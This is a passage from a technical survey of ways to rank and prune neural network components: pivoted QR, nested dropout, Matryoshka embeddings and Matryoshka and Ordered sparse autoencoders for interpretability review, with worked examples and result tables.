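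Chee, Damle and colleagues (2022), in *Model Preserving Compression for Neural Networks*, ran unlabelled examples through a network, applied pivoted QR to each layer's activations and kept the first k neurons. They then used the coefficients to adjust the next layer. In the four-neuron example, the method deletes neuron 2 and adds 0.967 times its outgoing weights to neuron 1's and 0.05 times its outgoing weights to neuron 3's. On the three sample tokens, the next layer receives exactly the same input as before. PCA can't remove neurons this way because its directions combine neuron outputs after the nonlinear step, and there is no obvious way to turn such a combination back into a neuron.

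Chee and colleagues tested the method on VGG-16, an image classifier. They halved the computation it needs and then retrained it briefly. They compared the resulting network with one produced by magnitude pruning, which removes the parts with the smallest weights, and with a second full-sized network trained from scratch.

| Network | Accuracy | Same answer as the original |
|---|---|---|
| Pruned with pivoted QR | 93.31% | 97.29% |
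| Pruned by magnitude | 93.56% | 93.15% |
| Trained from scratch | 93.60% | 93.02% |

All three are about equally accurate, but only the network pruned with pivoted QR agrees with the original clearly more often than an unrelated network does. In another test, the researchers left one of the ten image classes out of the pruning data. Without retraining, the network pruned with pivoted QR lost only a few percentage points of accuracy on the missing class, while the one pruned by magnitude lost almost all of its accuracy on that class. The chosen neurons evidently carried information about images outside the sample. However, classes of photographs share many visual features, and a rare behaviour in a language model may share less with ordinary text.

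In *STAT*, Flynn, Alvarez and colleagues (2024) extended the method to transformers. They also ranked attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between tokens, by stacking all of a head's outputs into one long column. On Llama-2 7B, this took about two and a half hours on one GPU, using 256 texts. Reducing the model from 6.74 to 6.30 billion parameters raised its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, from 5.12 to 5.62, and reducing it to 5.87 billion raised it to 6.43. A competing method that uses gradients reached a perplexity of 6.18 with 5.39 billion parameters, but took 17 hours on four larger GPUs.

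More recently, *On State Reduction in Linear Attention* (Nazari and Rusch, 2026) adapted rank-revealing QR to models that compress the preceding text into a memory of fixed size. Removing about half of the channels that address the memory often did only modest damage. Nazari and Rusch rejected PCA because these models apply a separate filter to each channel, and PCA would mix the channels.

Removing redundancy doesn't always make a difference. Chau and colleagues compared a slow greedy search with keeping the highest-variance neurons on small image classifiers, and the variance ranking gave similar results in far less time. The greedy search, which removed neurons one at a time, differs from pivoted QR but has the same aim. The results may be similar because freely chosen coefficients can compensate for a redundant set, as with neurons 1 and 2 in the example. A human reader can't compensate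 this way, so pruning results probably understate how much a reviewer loses by reading duplicates.

### Thinning a list of latents

Hardly any published work uses pivoted QR to decide what people should review. *Distribution-Aware Feature Selection for SAEs* (Oozeer, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) is the closest work on SAEs. It relates the choice of latents to column subset selection, but it scores each latent separately, by its norm or by how evenly its activity is spread, and uses the scores to train the SAE. The uses below follow from the mathematics, and nobody seems to have tested them with reviewers.

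To shorten a list of latents, a reviewer can run pivoted QR on a matrix with one column per latent, containing that latent's activation strengths over the sample. Using the decoder vectors instead would work poorly. In a 768-dimensional space, every vector's residual is zero after 768 choices, so the procedure can't rank any latents that are left.

Latents at the end of the resulting list have small remainders either because they duplicate earlier latents or because they were weak or rare to begin with. A reviewer who wants to skip only the duplicates can divide each latent's remaining norm by its original norm. The ratio is 0 for neuron 2 at the end of the example, but it would be 1 for neuron 4 even if that neuron were a hundred times weaker. *LinDeps* (2025), which prunes image networks, uses an adjustable threshold to decide when a channel is close enough to a combination of others to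 discard.

A latent with a small ratio isn't always a duplicate in the ordinary sense. Suppose one latent has strength 1 on 100 tokens of computer code, a second has strength 1 on only the 60 that are Python, and a third has strength 1 on only the 40 that are Java. The procedure chooses the general latent first. The Python and Java latents then tie, and after either is chosen, nothing remains of the other, because it equals the general latent minus the chosen one. If the Java latent is the one left over, it is mathematically redundant, but a reviewer looking for something specific to Java would still want to read it. Grouping such latents with the ones that predict them is safer than deleting them.

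A dictionary of 65,536 latents and a sample of a million tokens give a matrix with about 65 billion entries, though most are zero. Grigori and Xue multiply the matrix by a random one to get a sketch, which has far fewer rows but nearly preserves the lengths of the columns and the angles between them. They then use the sketch to choose the columns. If the sketch distorts squared lengths by at most half, the limit f on the coefficients grows by a factor of only √3. *Efficient QR-based Column Subset Selection through Randomized Sparse Embeddings* (Fakih and Grigori, 2025) develops a variant for matrices with many more columns than rows.

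Reviewers should keep the sample and the software settings with the list, because near-duplicates can swap places when the sample changes. In rare cases, the hardware can affect the order too. *New robust ScaLAPACK routine for computing the QR factorization with column pivoting* (2019) describes a matrix, built from Kahan's, on which an older program chose different columns when the processors were arranged differently.

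### Choosing which texts to read

After picking a latent, a reviewer usually reads the texts on which it is strongest. These can be very repetitive, such as ten copies of the same software licence. Pivoting on the rows of the matrix instead of its columns gives a more varied selection. *Block Discrete Empirical Interpolation Methods* (2022) describes this as running pivoted QR on the transposed matrix. *Optimal Sensor Placement in Gaussian Processes via Column Subset Selection* (2026) takes the same approach to a similar engineering problem, choosing where to place a limited number of sensors.

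The reviewer first collects texts on which the latent fires and represents each one by the model's full activation vector at the token where it fires. If the four columns of the earlier example were texts instead of neurons, the reviewer would read texts 1, 3 and 4 and skip text 2, the near-copy. It helps to scale each activation vector to length one before making the selection. Otherwise the selection would begin with tokens that have massive activations, whatever their content.

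An alternative is farthest-point sampling, which *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes as repeatedly adding the point farthest from those already selected. Without scaling, this method can select texts that differ only in activation strength. If one text has activations (3, 0) and another has (6, 0), pivoted QR treats the weaker one as a duplicate, while farthest-point sampling may select both because they are 3 apart. Having both can be useful when a latent means something different at low strength.

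Both methods favour unusual texts, so a reviewer can't use the selection to estimate how often the latent responds to each kind of text. That requires a random sample of the texts on which the latent fires.

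## Training a representation to put its coordinates in order

PCA and pivoted QR rank what a trained network has computed. A researcher can instead train a network to order its coordinates from most to least useful. The idea comes from search and compression, where short vectors take less space to store and less time to compare, and where users want to shorten a vector without recomputing it. The ordering also tells a reviewer which components to look at first. The two best-known methods are nested dropout, for autoencoders, and Matryoshka Representation Learning, for networks trained on a task such as classifying images.

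### Why an ordinary autoencoder has no order

The simplest case is a linear autoencoder. It is like an SAE without the nonlinear step or the limit on how many units can be active, and it has no more units than the activation has entries. It encodes a centred activation x as K units, z = W₁x, and rebuilds it as x̂ = W₂z.

For any invertible matrix A, replacing W₁ with AW₁ and W₂ with W₂A⁻¹ leaves every reconstruction unchanged, because A⁻¹A cancels. Training therefore finds the space that the first K principal components span, but not the components themselves. A can reorder the units, rescale them or mix them. Kanavati and colleagues consider mixing by rotation the worst of these, because it combines separate sources into one unit. They call it the main reason that learned representations aren't reproducible.

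### Nested dropout

Rippel, Gelbart and Adams (2014), in *Learning Ordered Representations with Nested Dropout*, removed this freedom by training the autoencoder on shortened codes. Ordinary dropout, a common training technique, switches units off at random and independently of one another. Nested dropout switches them off only from the end of the list:

1. Encode an example into K units.
2. Draw a number b between 1 and K from a fixed distribution p.
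3. Set units b + 1 to K to zero.
4. Decode from the first b units and adjust the weights to reduce the error.

Unit 5 is therefore never active in training without units 1 to 4. If C_b is the average squared error when the decoder has only the first b units, the loss is

C = p(1)C₁ + p(2)C₂ + … + p(K)C_K

Rippel and colleagues used a geometric distribution, p(b) = (1 − ρ)ρᵇ⁻¹, so each unit's chance of being kept is ρ times that of the unit before it.

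A rearrangement shows why earlier units have to carry more. Let Δ_b = C_{b−1} − C_b be the reduction in error from adding unit b, where C₀ is the error with no units at all. Let q_b be the probability that training keeps unit b, which is the probability of drawing b or a higher number. Then the sum telescopes to

C = C₀ − (q₁Δ₁ + q₂Δ₂ + … + q_KΔ_K)

The first weight, q₁, is 1, and each later weight is smaller than the one before by p(b), so the same reduction in error lowers the loss more if it comes from an earlier unit.

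The table shows the effect in the toy layer, whose components A, B and C have variances of 100, 9 and about 0.009. It compares three ways of assigning the components to three units when b is equally likely to be 1, 2 or 3.

| Units 1, 2 and 3 | Error with unit 1 | Error with units 1 and 2 | Error with all three | Nested dropout loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 9.009 | 0.009 | 0 | 3.01 |
| B, A, C | 100.009 | 0.009 | 0 | 33.34 |
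| (A + B)/√2, (A − B)/√2, C | 54.509 | 0.009 | 0 | 18.17 |

An ordinary autoencoder with two or three units has the same error in every row, so its training doesn't favor one row over another. The rows differ only in the one-unit error, which nested dropout includes in the loss.

### The theorem for linear autoencoders

Rippel and colleagues proved that nested dropout recovers PCA exactly if the decoder's columns are perpendicular and have length one, and if p(b) is positive for every b. The loss then has a single global optimum, the first K principal components in order of variance. *Regularized linear autoencoders recover the principal components, eventually* (Bao, Lucas and colleagues, 2020) makes explicit that the eigenvalues must also be distinct and that the sign of each component remains free.

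The proof uses the Eckart–Young theorem, which shows that the first b principal components minimise C_b for every b. PCA therefore minimises every term of the loss at once. Because all the terms have positive weights, any other optimal solution must also minimise every term. Its first unit must lie along the first principal component v₁, and its first two units must span the same plane as v₁ and v₂. The second unit is perpendicular to the first, so it must be v₂ or −v₂. The same argument determines each remaining unit up to sign.

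One of the terms is C_K, the error with all K units. The ordered autoencoder can therefore reconstruct activations from its full code as accurately as an unordered one can. But computing principal components directly is faster than training an autoencoder to find them. Training is worthwhile for networks with nonlinear layers, but the theorem doesn't extend to deep networks.

### What changes in deep networks

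Rippel and colleagues also trained deep autoencoders, with tens of millions of parameters, on about 79 million small images. They offered no proof that the resulting units are unique. Suppose a deep autoencoder has two units, z₁ and z₂, and the second is replaced with z₂ + z₁². A flexible decoder that receives both units can subtract z₁² to recover z₂, and one that receives only z₁ is unaffected. Every prefix reconstructs as well as before, so two training runs could differ in this way and both be perfectly ordered. But the second unit now measures something else, and a reviewer who reads the texts on which it is strongest will find some that are there only because z₁ is large.

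A unit in a deep autoencoder also has no fixed direction in the activations, because its contribution to the reconstruction can depend on the values of the other units. A reviewer therefore can't remove that contribution by subtracting a multiple of one vector, as they could for a PCA component or an SAE latent.

Training a model to order its dimensions can also lower the probability it assigns to new data. Bekasov and Murray (2020), in *Ordering Dimensions with Nested Dropout Normalizing Flows*, applied nested dropout to flows, which are invertible networks that assign a probability to each input. On three-dimensional Gaussian data, one parameterisation of a linear flow matched PCA's reconstructions without lowering the probability of the data. Another, which included a fixed random permutation, gave more variable results with the same loss. On images of clothing, nested dropout greatly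 improved reconstructions from fewer than 250 of the 1,024 dimensions, but the log-likelihood of new images got about 4% worse.

For some losses, uniqueness holds in nonlinear networks too. In *Eigenfunction Extraction for Ordered Representation Learning*, Varıcı, Tsai and colleagues (2025) studied networks that learn from pairs of related inputs, such as two crops of the same picture. Several common losses are minimized when the network's coordinates span the leading eigenfunctions of a kernel, a function that measures how much more often two inputs occur as a pair than chance would predict. These eigenfunctions are the counterpart of principal components. Ordinary training recovers only their span, but minimizing the sum of the same loss over every prefix of the coordinates recovers each eigenfunction in order, up to scale. Replacing z₂ with z₂ + z₁² no longer gives an equally good solution,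 because these losses compare inputs through sums over coordinates and have no flexible decoder to undo the change.

The result assumes distinct eigenvalues and a network that reaches the global optimum. On small synthetic problems with known answers, training with nested versions of the two main losses gave mean squared errors of about 0.07 to 0.14, for functions whose mean square is 1. Varıcı and colleagues also describe a way to order a finished embedding by computing the eigenvectors of a small matrix. This requires no retraining, so it works on commercial models that only the company can retrain.

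### Why late units learn slowly

Nested dropout trains later units on fewer examples. With ρ = 0.9, training keeps the 50th unit on about 0.6% of examples and the 100th on about one in 34,000. The 100th unit gets so little gradient, the signal used to adjust weights, that it may hardly change. Ordinary penalties on large weights make this worse because their fixed strength overwhelms the weak gradients of late units. Rippel and colleagues therefore set the penalty for each unit in proportion to that unit's gradient.

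Their main remedy is unit sweeping. An early unit is usually active without the units far below it, so it can converge before they do. Once the first unit converges, the researcher fixes its weights and trains the rest, then fixes the second, and so on. The geometric distribution suits this procedure because it is memoryless. Among draws that reach unit 51, the chance of also reaching unit 52 is ρ, the same as the chance of reaching the second unit at the start. *Orthogonal Dendritic Intrinsic Networks* (2026) describes a related method that trains a series of autoencoders, each of which adds new units and freezes the earlier ones. Varıcı and colleagues warn that learning one function at a time is very inefficient when there are many, and can give worse solutions than learning them together.

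Bao and colleagues instead removed the randomness by computing the weighted sum of all K errors at every step, so every unit is trained at every step. Their method still converges slowly. Training quickly finds the right subspace, because a wrong one raises the error a lot, but it is slow to rotate the units within that subspace, because rotation changes the loss much less. For example, if two components had variances of 4.1 and 4, mixing them equally would raise the one-unit error by only 0.05.

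The condition number measures this difficulty. It is the ratio of the steepest to the shallowest curvature of the loss near its optimum, and the larger it is, the more steps gradient descent needs. Bao and colleagues showed that for the deterministic version it is at least

8(K − 1)² λ₁ / (λ₁ − λ_K)

where λ₁ and λ_K are the largest and smallest of the K eigenvalues. This is at least 2,888 for 20 units and nearly 8 million for 1,000, even if the researcher knows the eigenvalues and chooses the best possible p. In an experiment with 1,000-dimensional synthetic data, the method failed to bring a large number of units close to the principal components within 50,000 passes over the data. The Adam training algorithm helped, but didn't solve the problem. An update rule with an explicit rotation step was much faster, though Bao and colleagues developed it only for linear autoencoders.

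The slow rotation barely changes the training loss, so someone who stops when the loss levels off may have the right subspace without realizing that its units are still mixed together and not yet fully ordered.

### Matryoshka Representation Learning

Kusupati, Bhatt and colleagues (2022), in *Matryoshka Representation Learning*, made ordered training practical for large networks with two changes. They replaced reconstruction with whatever loss the network already uses, and they applied it to only a few prefix lengths. The method's name comes from Russian nesting dolls. If z is the embedding of an input with label y, the loss is

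L = Σ c_m ℓ(W⁽ᵐ⁾z₁:ₘ, y), summed over the chosen lengths m

where z₁:ₘ is the first m coordinates, W⁽ᵐ⁾ is a linear classifier for that length, ℓ is the usual classification loss and c_m is a weight, which they set to 1. For ResNet-50, an image classifier with embeddings of 2,048 numbers, they used nine lengths: 8, 16, 32 and so on up to 2,048. A cheaper variant uses the first m columns of one shared classifier instead of nine separate ones.

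The table shows their results on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They gave each test image the label of the training image with the nearest embedding. The first two columns of results are for an ordinary 2,048-number embedding shortened either by choosing coordinates at random or by keeping the leading directions of a singular value decomposition, which is closely related to PCA.

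| Numbers kept | Random coordinates | Leading directions | Network trained at that size | Matryoshka prefix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2.4% | 19.1% | 58.9% | 62.2% |
| 32 | 32.9% | 60.8% | 68.8% | 69.5% |
| 128 | 60.9% | 69.6% | 69.4% | 70.5% |
| 512 | 68.8% | 71.1% | 70.2% | 70.8% |
| 2,048 | 71.2% | 71.2% | 71.2% | 71.0% |

The first eight numbers of a Matryoshka embedding perform far better than any eight derived from the ordinary embedding, and slightly better than a network trained at that size. At 512 numbers or more, ordering the ordinary embedding after training works just as well. Kusupati and colleagues trained each network only once, so the differences of a point or less may be due to chance.

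Prefix lengths that weren't in the loss also worked. An image model trained at lengths of 12 and 24 had an accuracy of 53.6% at 12, 58.4% at 16 and 62.8% at 24. But a longer prefix wasn't better for every image. If one could choose the best length for each image, accuracy would rise by up to 4.6 percentage points.

Short prefixes mainly captured broad categories, and finer distinctions came later in the vector. With only the first eight numbers, the network confused similar snakes, and its accuracy on 31 broad groups fell much less than its accuracy on individual classes. A reviewer who stops early may learn that a network recognises snakes without learning which ones it can tell apart.

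### Shortening embeddings in 2025 and 2026

Shortened embeddings are now common in text search, and how well they perform depends on the task and on how much the user cuts. *Natural Language Code Retrieval for 1C:Enterprise* (2026) trained a model with the Matryoshka loss to find code for a business software platform. The model kept 99.9% of its search performance with 256 of its 768 numbers, 97.5% with 128 and 83.9% with 32. *Benchmarking Patent Embeddings* (2026) shortened the embeddings of five patent-search models. All five kept at least 94% of their performance at 512 numbers and at least 88% at 256, but one fell to 62.5% at 64.

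Much of this robustness doesn't come from ordered training. *To MRL or not to MRL* (Takeshita, Takeshita and colleagues, 2026) compared text models trained with and without the Matryoshka loss, shortening both in the same way. The ordinary models were competitive and often better unless at least 80% of the numbers were cut. SBERT's *Matryoshka Embeddings*, the documentation of a widely used software library, reports a modest difference even beyond that point. At 8.3% of full size, its Matryoshka model kept 98.4% of its performance, compared with 96.5% for the standard model.

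Embeddings can be cut even further for some tasks. *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings* (2025) found that embeddings built from large language models performed almost as well on classification when cut to about 128 numbers, less than 4% of the total, but lost more performance on search and similarity judgements.

The 2022 results already showed signs of this redundancy. A random 512 of the 2,048 coordinates in the ordinary ImageNet embedding gave 68.8% accuracy, compared with 71.2% for the whole vector. Kusupati and colleagues suggest that ordinary training tends to spread information over the entire vector. If so, almost any large subset of coordinates works, and no coordinate is an obvious one to read first.

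Good performance from a prefix is therefore weak evidence that a vector is ordered. A better test compares the prefix with other sets of coordinates of the same size. *Peeling the Matryoshka* (2026) ran this test on three text models trained with the Matryoshka loss and measured how often neighbouring texts belonged to the same fine-grained category. The first coordinates did better than both shuffled coordinates and the last ones, and their advantage was largest at short lengths. A reviewer can run this comparison on any embedding before trusting its order.

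### The order follows the training loss

The order that training produces depends on what the loss rewards. *Objective-Specific Privileged Bases via Full-Prefix Matryoshka Learning* (Talukder, Chlenski and Pe'er, 2026) demonstrates this with synthetic data in which two reasonable orders have no direction in common. Each example has 69 entries and belongs to one of 20 classes. Fifty of the entries are noise. They include the entries with the largest variances but carry no information about the class. The other 19 vary little within a class, but their averages differ between classes.

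Talukder and colleagues trained linear encoders with a loss on the first unit, the first two units, and so on up to the full set. With a reconstruction loss, the units lined up with the principal components, so the first units captured the noise. The units lined up with the directions that best separate the classes when the loss was Fisher's criterion, which favors large differences between classes relative to the spread within them. This second result was much weaker on real images of clothing, which the researchers attribute to training that didn't reach the optimum.

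With 20 classes, at most 19 directions can separate the class averages. Fisher's criterion therefore gives no basis for ranking a 20th direction, even if it has high variance or matters for another task. An embedding trained for one purpose may place information that a reviewer needs among its last coordinates, or leave it out.

Training on a task loss can also put several components into one coordinate. If a researcher trained a Matryoshka encoder to predict the toy layer's output, 0.01A + 0.5B + 2C, the encoder could store the whole sum in its first coordinate, leaving nothing for the others to add. That first coordinate would be the most useful one possible for the task, but a reviewer couldn't use it to examine A, B and C separately.

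Within one task, though, the order of the coordinates can be quite informative. Talukder and colleagues trained a small nonlinear network to recognise handwritten digits with 16 coordinates and a loss at every prefix length. The average size of a coordinate had a rank correlation of 0.96 with how well that coordinate alone could separate the digits. When they instead imposed an order by penalising later coordinates more heavily, the correlation was 0.85. The penalised network also needed about six coordinates to come close to its full accuracy, while the one with prefix losses needed about three.

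### A few prefix lengths order only blocks

The standard Matryoshka loss doesn't fix the order of individual coordinates. With lengths of 8, 16, 32 and so on, every prefix in the loss contains either all of coordinates 9 to 16 or none of them. Rotating those eight coordinates among themselves, and adjusting the classifiers to match, leaves all nine losses the same. The loss therefore puts coordinates 1 to 8 before coordinates 9 to 16 as a group, but it doesn't determine the order within each group, and each coordinate may be a mixture. The same thing happens in nested dropout where p(b) is zero, because units b and b + 1 then have equal weights in the telescoping sum.

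The blocks double in size, so the problem grows towards the end of the vector. In the ResNet-50 embedding, the last block runs from coordinate 1,025 to 2,048 and contains half of the coordinates.

Talukder and colleagues compared linear autoencoders trained on a few prefix lengths with ones trained on all of them. When the loss includes every length, it determines each unit except for its sign, and the units matched the principal components almost perfectly on synthetic data and clothing images. The match was slightly worse for late components with nearly equal variances. With only a few lengths, the units didn't match the principal components consistently.

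Using every length takes little extra computation in a linear model because the errors share most of their calculations. In a nonlinear network, each length needs its own pass through the classifier, so a 2,048-number embedding would need 2,048 passes instead of nine. Drawing a random length at each step avoids the extra passes, but late coordinates are again trained weakly. The same choice arises with sparse dictionaries, and *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) experiments with both fixed and random lengths.

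Other parts of a network may limit the rotations. ResNet-50 computes its embedding by averaging values that can't be negative, and most rotations would produce negative ones. A penalty on the absolute size of each coordinate also favours particular axes, and the Adam optimizer may too, as Elhage and colleagues suggested for the residual stream. These effects can make individual coordinates more meaningful, but they don't rank them within a block.

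A researcher can also build the ranking into the model. *SpecMRL* (2026) adds a step that computes perpendicular directions and sorts them by learned importance. This method performed better than both the standard Matryoshka method and a version with perpendicular directions but no sorting.

Standard training doesn't rank the coordinates within a block, so the reviewer has to add a second ranking. For example, someone with time for 12 coordinates of the ResNet-50 embedding can read the first eight, but then has to choose four from the next eight. Pivoted QR can choose four of the existing coordinates. PCA within the block can find four new directions instead, which is reasonable only if the original axes have no special meaning.

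## Training sparse dictionaries in nested blocks or in strict order

Sorting an SAE's latents after training can't restore a concept that training has spread over several latents. Two common distortions, feature splitting and feature absorption, change which latents exist and how high each ranks. Researchers first applied the Matryoshka loss to SAEs to reduce these distortions, and it also put the latents in a rough order. The Ordered SAE extends the same loss to every position in the dictionary.

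### How sparsity splits and absorbs concepts

In feature splitting, a small SAE may have one latent for punctuation, while a larger SAE may have separate latents for commas, full stops and question marks, and none for punctuation in general. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) models this by giving each new latent the old latent's direction and a share of its tokens, so the new energies add up to the old one. If a latent with an energy of 0.10 splits evenly into five, each has an energy of 0.02. A reviewer who skips latents with energies below 0.05 would have read the original latent but none of the five new ones.

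In feature absorption, a general latent remains but stops firing on some of the cases it should cover. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues trained SAEs of several sizes on a small language model trained on children's stories. In an SAE with 300 latents, one latent fired on "she", "girl" and female names, including "Lily". In an SAE with 1,000 latents, the matching latent no longer fired on "Lily", because a separate latent fired on that name instead. Someone who looked only at the general latent might conclude that the model doesn't treat Lily as a female name.

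Absorption happens because it reduces the number of active latents. Suppose punctuation is present on 10% of tokens and commas on 4%, both at strength 1 and along perpendicular directions w₁ and w₂. Every comma is also punctuation, so the activation on a comma contains w₁ + w₂. A faithful dictionary represents this sum with two latents, while an absorbing dictionary turns the punctuation latent off and uses a single comma latent that points along w₁ + w₂, with strength √2.

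| Dictionary | Active latents per token | Energy of punctuation latent | Energy of comma latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Absorbing | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.08 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct the activations perfectly, so training favors the one with fewer active latents. Shi and colleagues give a general version of this result. In this example, absorption also reverses the ranking, because the comma latent takes over the punctuation latent's energy on commas.

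A related distortion, composition, merges independent concepts. An SAE may have a latent for "red triangle" instead of separate latents for "red" and "triangle", which again saves an active latent whenever both are present. All three distortions tend to get worse as dictionaries grow, because a larger dictionary has room for more specialised latents.

### The Matryoshka loss for SAEs

Bussmann and colleagues counter this by requiring the first part of the dictionary to work without the rest. They choose a few sizes m₁ < m₂ < … < M, where M is the full number of latents, and minimise

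L = Σ ‖x − x̂ₘ‖², summed over the chosen sizes m

where x̂ₘ = c + z₁d₁ + … + zₘdₘ is the reconstruction from the first m latents. A further term discourages latents from going permanently silent. The encoder computes the strengths once for the whole dictionary, and each reconstruction uses only the first m of them.

In the punctuation example, suppose the punctuation latent is in the first block and the comma latent is in the second. On a comma, the first block of a faithful dictionary misses only w₂, for a squared error of 1. In an absorbing dictionary, the first block has no active latents, so it misses both parts, for a squared error of 2. Absorption therefore raises the first block's average error from 0.04 to 0.08, which can outweigh the benefit of having fewer active latents.

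The loss does not protect against absorption within a block. If both latents are in the first block, every reconstruction in the loss includes both, and the absorbing dictionary again has the lower loss. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) warns that latents within a prefix can still be redundant or composed.

### Results on Gemma-2-2B

For their main experiment, Bussmann and colleagues trained dictionaries of 65,536 latents on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, using 500 million tokens. The nested sizes were 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536. The ordinary SAEs in the comparison had the same total size and used the same sparsity rule, BatchTopK, which fixes the average number of active latents per token but lets the number vary from one token to the next.

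To measure absorption, the researchers trained simple classifiers, called probes, to detect a token's first letter from the model's activations. They then found the latents that matched each letter and counted how often those latents failed to fire because a latent for a specific token fired instead. The table gives the results at an average of 40 active latents per token.

| Measure | Ordinary SAE | Matryoshka SAE |
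|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |

The Matryoshka SAE explained two percentage points less variance than the SAE it was compared with, and had a tenth of the absorption. When the researchers fed the reconstructions back into the language model, its prediction loss was similar for both SAEs at higher numbers of active latents. Training the Matryoshka SAE with five nested sizes took about 50% longer.

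First letters are a convenient test because the right answer is known, but they are only one kind of concept. Shi and colleagues also point out that absorption rates compare an SAE with the directions that probes find, which may differ from the units the model uses. Two other results suggest that the improvement isn't limited to spelling. The decoder directions of the Matryoshka latents were less similar to one another, and a second, smaller SAE trained on those directions explained 42% of their variance, compared with 55% for the directions of an ordinary dictionary. Matryoshka latents therefore seem to have fewer components in common.

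Matryoshka SAEs also did much better on SCR and TPP, two benchmark scores that test whether removing the latents for one concept leaves others intact, but these reported gains are less secure. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) recommends against using either score. TPP got worse the longer an SAE trained, and SCR was negatively correlated with the known truth on synthetic data when the test removed many latents. The paper didn't evaluate the absorption measure.

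The number of blocks and their weights also matter. With ten blocks instead of five, absorption fell slightly, but the language model's predictions from the reconstructions got clearly worse. When Bussmann and colleagues weighted each block's error by the number of latents it added, the predictions improved but absorption rose. Chanin trained four Matryoshka variants with different numbers of levels, three times each. Only seven of 34 measures differed reliably between the variants, so there is little evidence to guide the choice of how many blocks to use.

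### Hedging in the first block

Small inner dictionaries cause another distortion, which Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) call hedging. Their paper, *Feature Hedging*, shows that an SAE with too few latents to represent every concept can lower its error by mixing correlated concepts into one latent.

If the first block in the punctuation example has room for only one latent, and that latent points along punctuation alone, the block's average error is 0.04. The best direction contains half as much comma as punctuation, which cuts the error to 0.02. This direction is calculated in the same way as PCA's mixing angle, with the energies 0.10 and 0.04 in place of the variances. In an experiment with a single latent, where a child concept was present on a fifth of its parent's tokens, the trained latent contained about a quarter as much of the child as of the parent, close to the formula's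 prediction of 0.24.

Chanin and colleagues tested for hedging in SAEs trained on language models by adding 64 latents to a trained SAE and continuing to train it. If the old latents had contained parts of other concepts, the new latents should take over those parts, and the old latents' directions should shift along the new ones by more than chance. The old directions shifted by more than chance at every width tested, from 128 to 65,536 latents, and by much more at widths of 4,096 and below.

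The first block in the Gemma experiment has 2,048 latents, well inside that range. Matryoshka training thus removes some absorption but adds hedging, and the hedging is worst in the block that a reviewer reads first. Chanin and colleagues improved the balance by changing the relative weights of the levels, but both problems remained.

*Tree SAE* (2026) points out that Matryoshka SAEs don't indicate which specific latent (the child) belongs to which general one (the parent). A reviewer who finds a punctuation latent in the first block has to search the later blocks for its children, and the usual similarity measure can return pairs that aren't parent and child.

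### Released dictionaries

The largest public use of the method so far is Gemma Scope 2, a collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 3 models. Google DeepMind trained it with a version of the Matryoshka loss and a penalty on latents that fire very often. According to McDougall and colleagues, an aggressive form of this penalty can eliminate every latent that fires on more than 10% of tokens. A concept present on a third of all tokens then can't have one latent to itself, however important it is, so the penalty affects what can appear at the top of the list.

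McDougall and colleagues checked the order of the latents in one of the smaller models and found that early latents fired considerably more often than later ones, but that the latents weren't strictly sorted by frequency. One would expect this if latents that fire rarely but strongly can also come early. The paper still lists whether Matryoshka SAEs resolve feature splitting as an open question.

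The same team also used prefixes to build dictionaries that cover several layers at once, starting with the first latents from each single-layer SAE. Many of these latents represented the same concept at different layers, so the team went through the layers in order and, for each latent they chose, removed its closest match in later layers. Reviewers who work through several layers will find the same duplicates.

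General latents in these dictionaries don't always stay active when they should. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, compared the latents active on a noun with and without adjectives in front of it. A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so adding "yellow" should activate more latents and leave the noun's latents active. Instead, some of the noun's latents switched off. This may be a flaw in the SAE, or the model may represent the noun differently after an adjective.

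Another public set, described in the post *a bunch of matryoshka saes*, has a much smaller first block of 128 latents. According to the post, this block should contain the most frequent concepts. One latent, for example, tracks prepositions and similar words, though very noisily. At a minute per latent, a reviewer could read this block in an afternoon, while a first block of 2,048 would take 34 hours. The loss doesn't determine the order of latents within either block.

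### The Ordered SAE

Wang and colleagues removed the blocks. In the Ordered SAE, every latent ends a prefix of its own, and the loss is a weighted sum over all of them:

L = p(1)‖x − x̂₁‖² + p(2)‖x − x̂₂‖² + … + p(M)‖x − x̂_M‖²

This is the nested dropout loss with an SAE as the autoencoder. Wang and colleagues compute the sum directly instead of drawing random lengths. Few latents are active on any one token, so many terms in the sum are equal. If 80 are active, the reconstruction changes at only 80 positions, so there are at most 81 different errors to compute. Training still takes more computation than with a few blocks.

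Wang and colleagues use two measures to compare runs that started from different random seeds. First, they pair each latent in one run with a latent in the other so that the total cosine similarity is as high as possible. Let d_j be the direction of latent j in the first run, and let π(j) be the position of its partner, with direction d′_π(j), in the second. Then

stability = (1/M) Σ d_j · d′_π(j)

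orderedness = 1 − 6 Σ (j − π(j))² / (M(M² − 1))

with both sums running over all M latents. Stability is the average cosine similarity of the pairs, and orderedness is the rank correlation of their positions. If two runs find the same four latents but swap the first two, stability is 1 and orderedness is 0.8. If the second run has them in reverse, stability is still 1 but orderedness is −1.

Orderedness depends only on positions, so it can be high even if the paired latents have little in common. It can also be high when the order is random over long stretches. If two runs with the five Gemma blocks had the same latents in each block, but in random order within the block, their orderedness over the whole dictionary would still average about 0.83. Someone who plans to read 100 latents should therefore calculate both measures for the first 100.

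### Tests on synthetic data

Wang and colleagues first tested the method on data generated from 100 known directions in 80 dimensions, with five active in each example and the earlier directions active more often. They trained each type of SAE from ten seeds and compared the results with one another and with the true directions.

| Type of SAE | Stability between runs | Stability against truth | Orderedness against truth | Reconstruction error |
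|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.02 | 0.026 |
| Matryoshka, fixed sizes | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.034 |
| Matryoshka, random sizes | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.031 |
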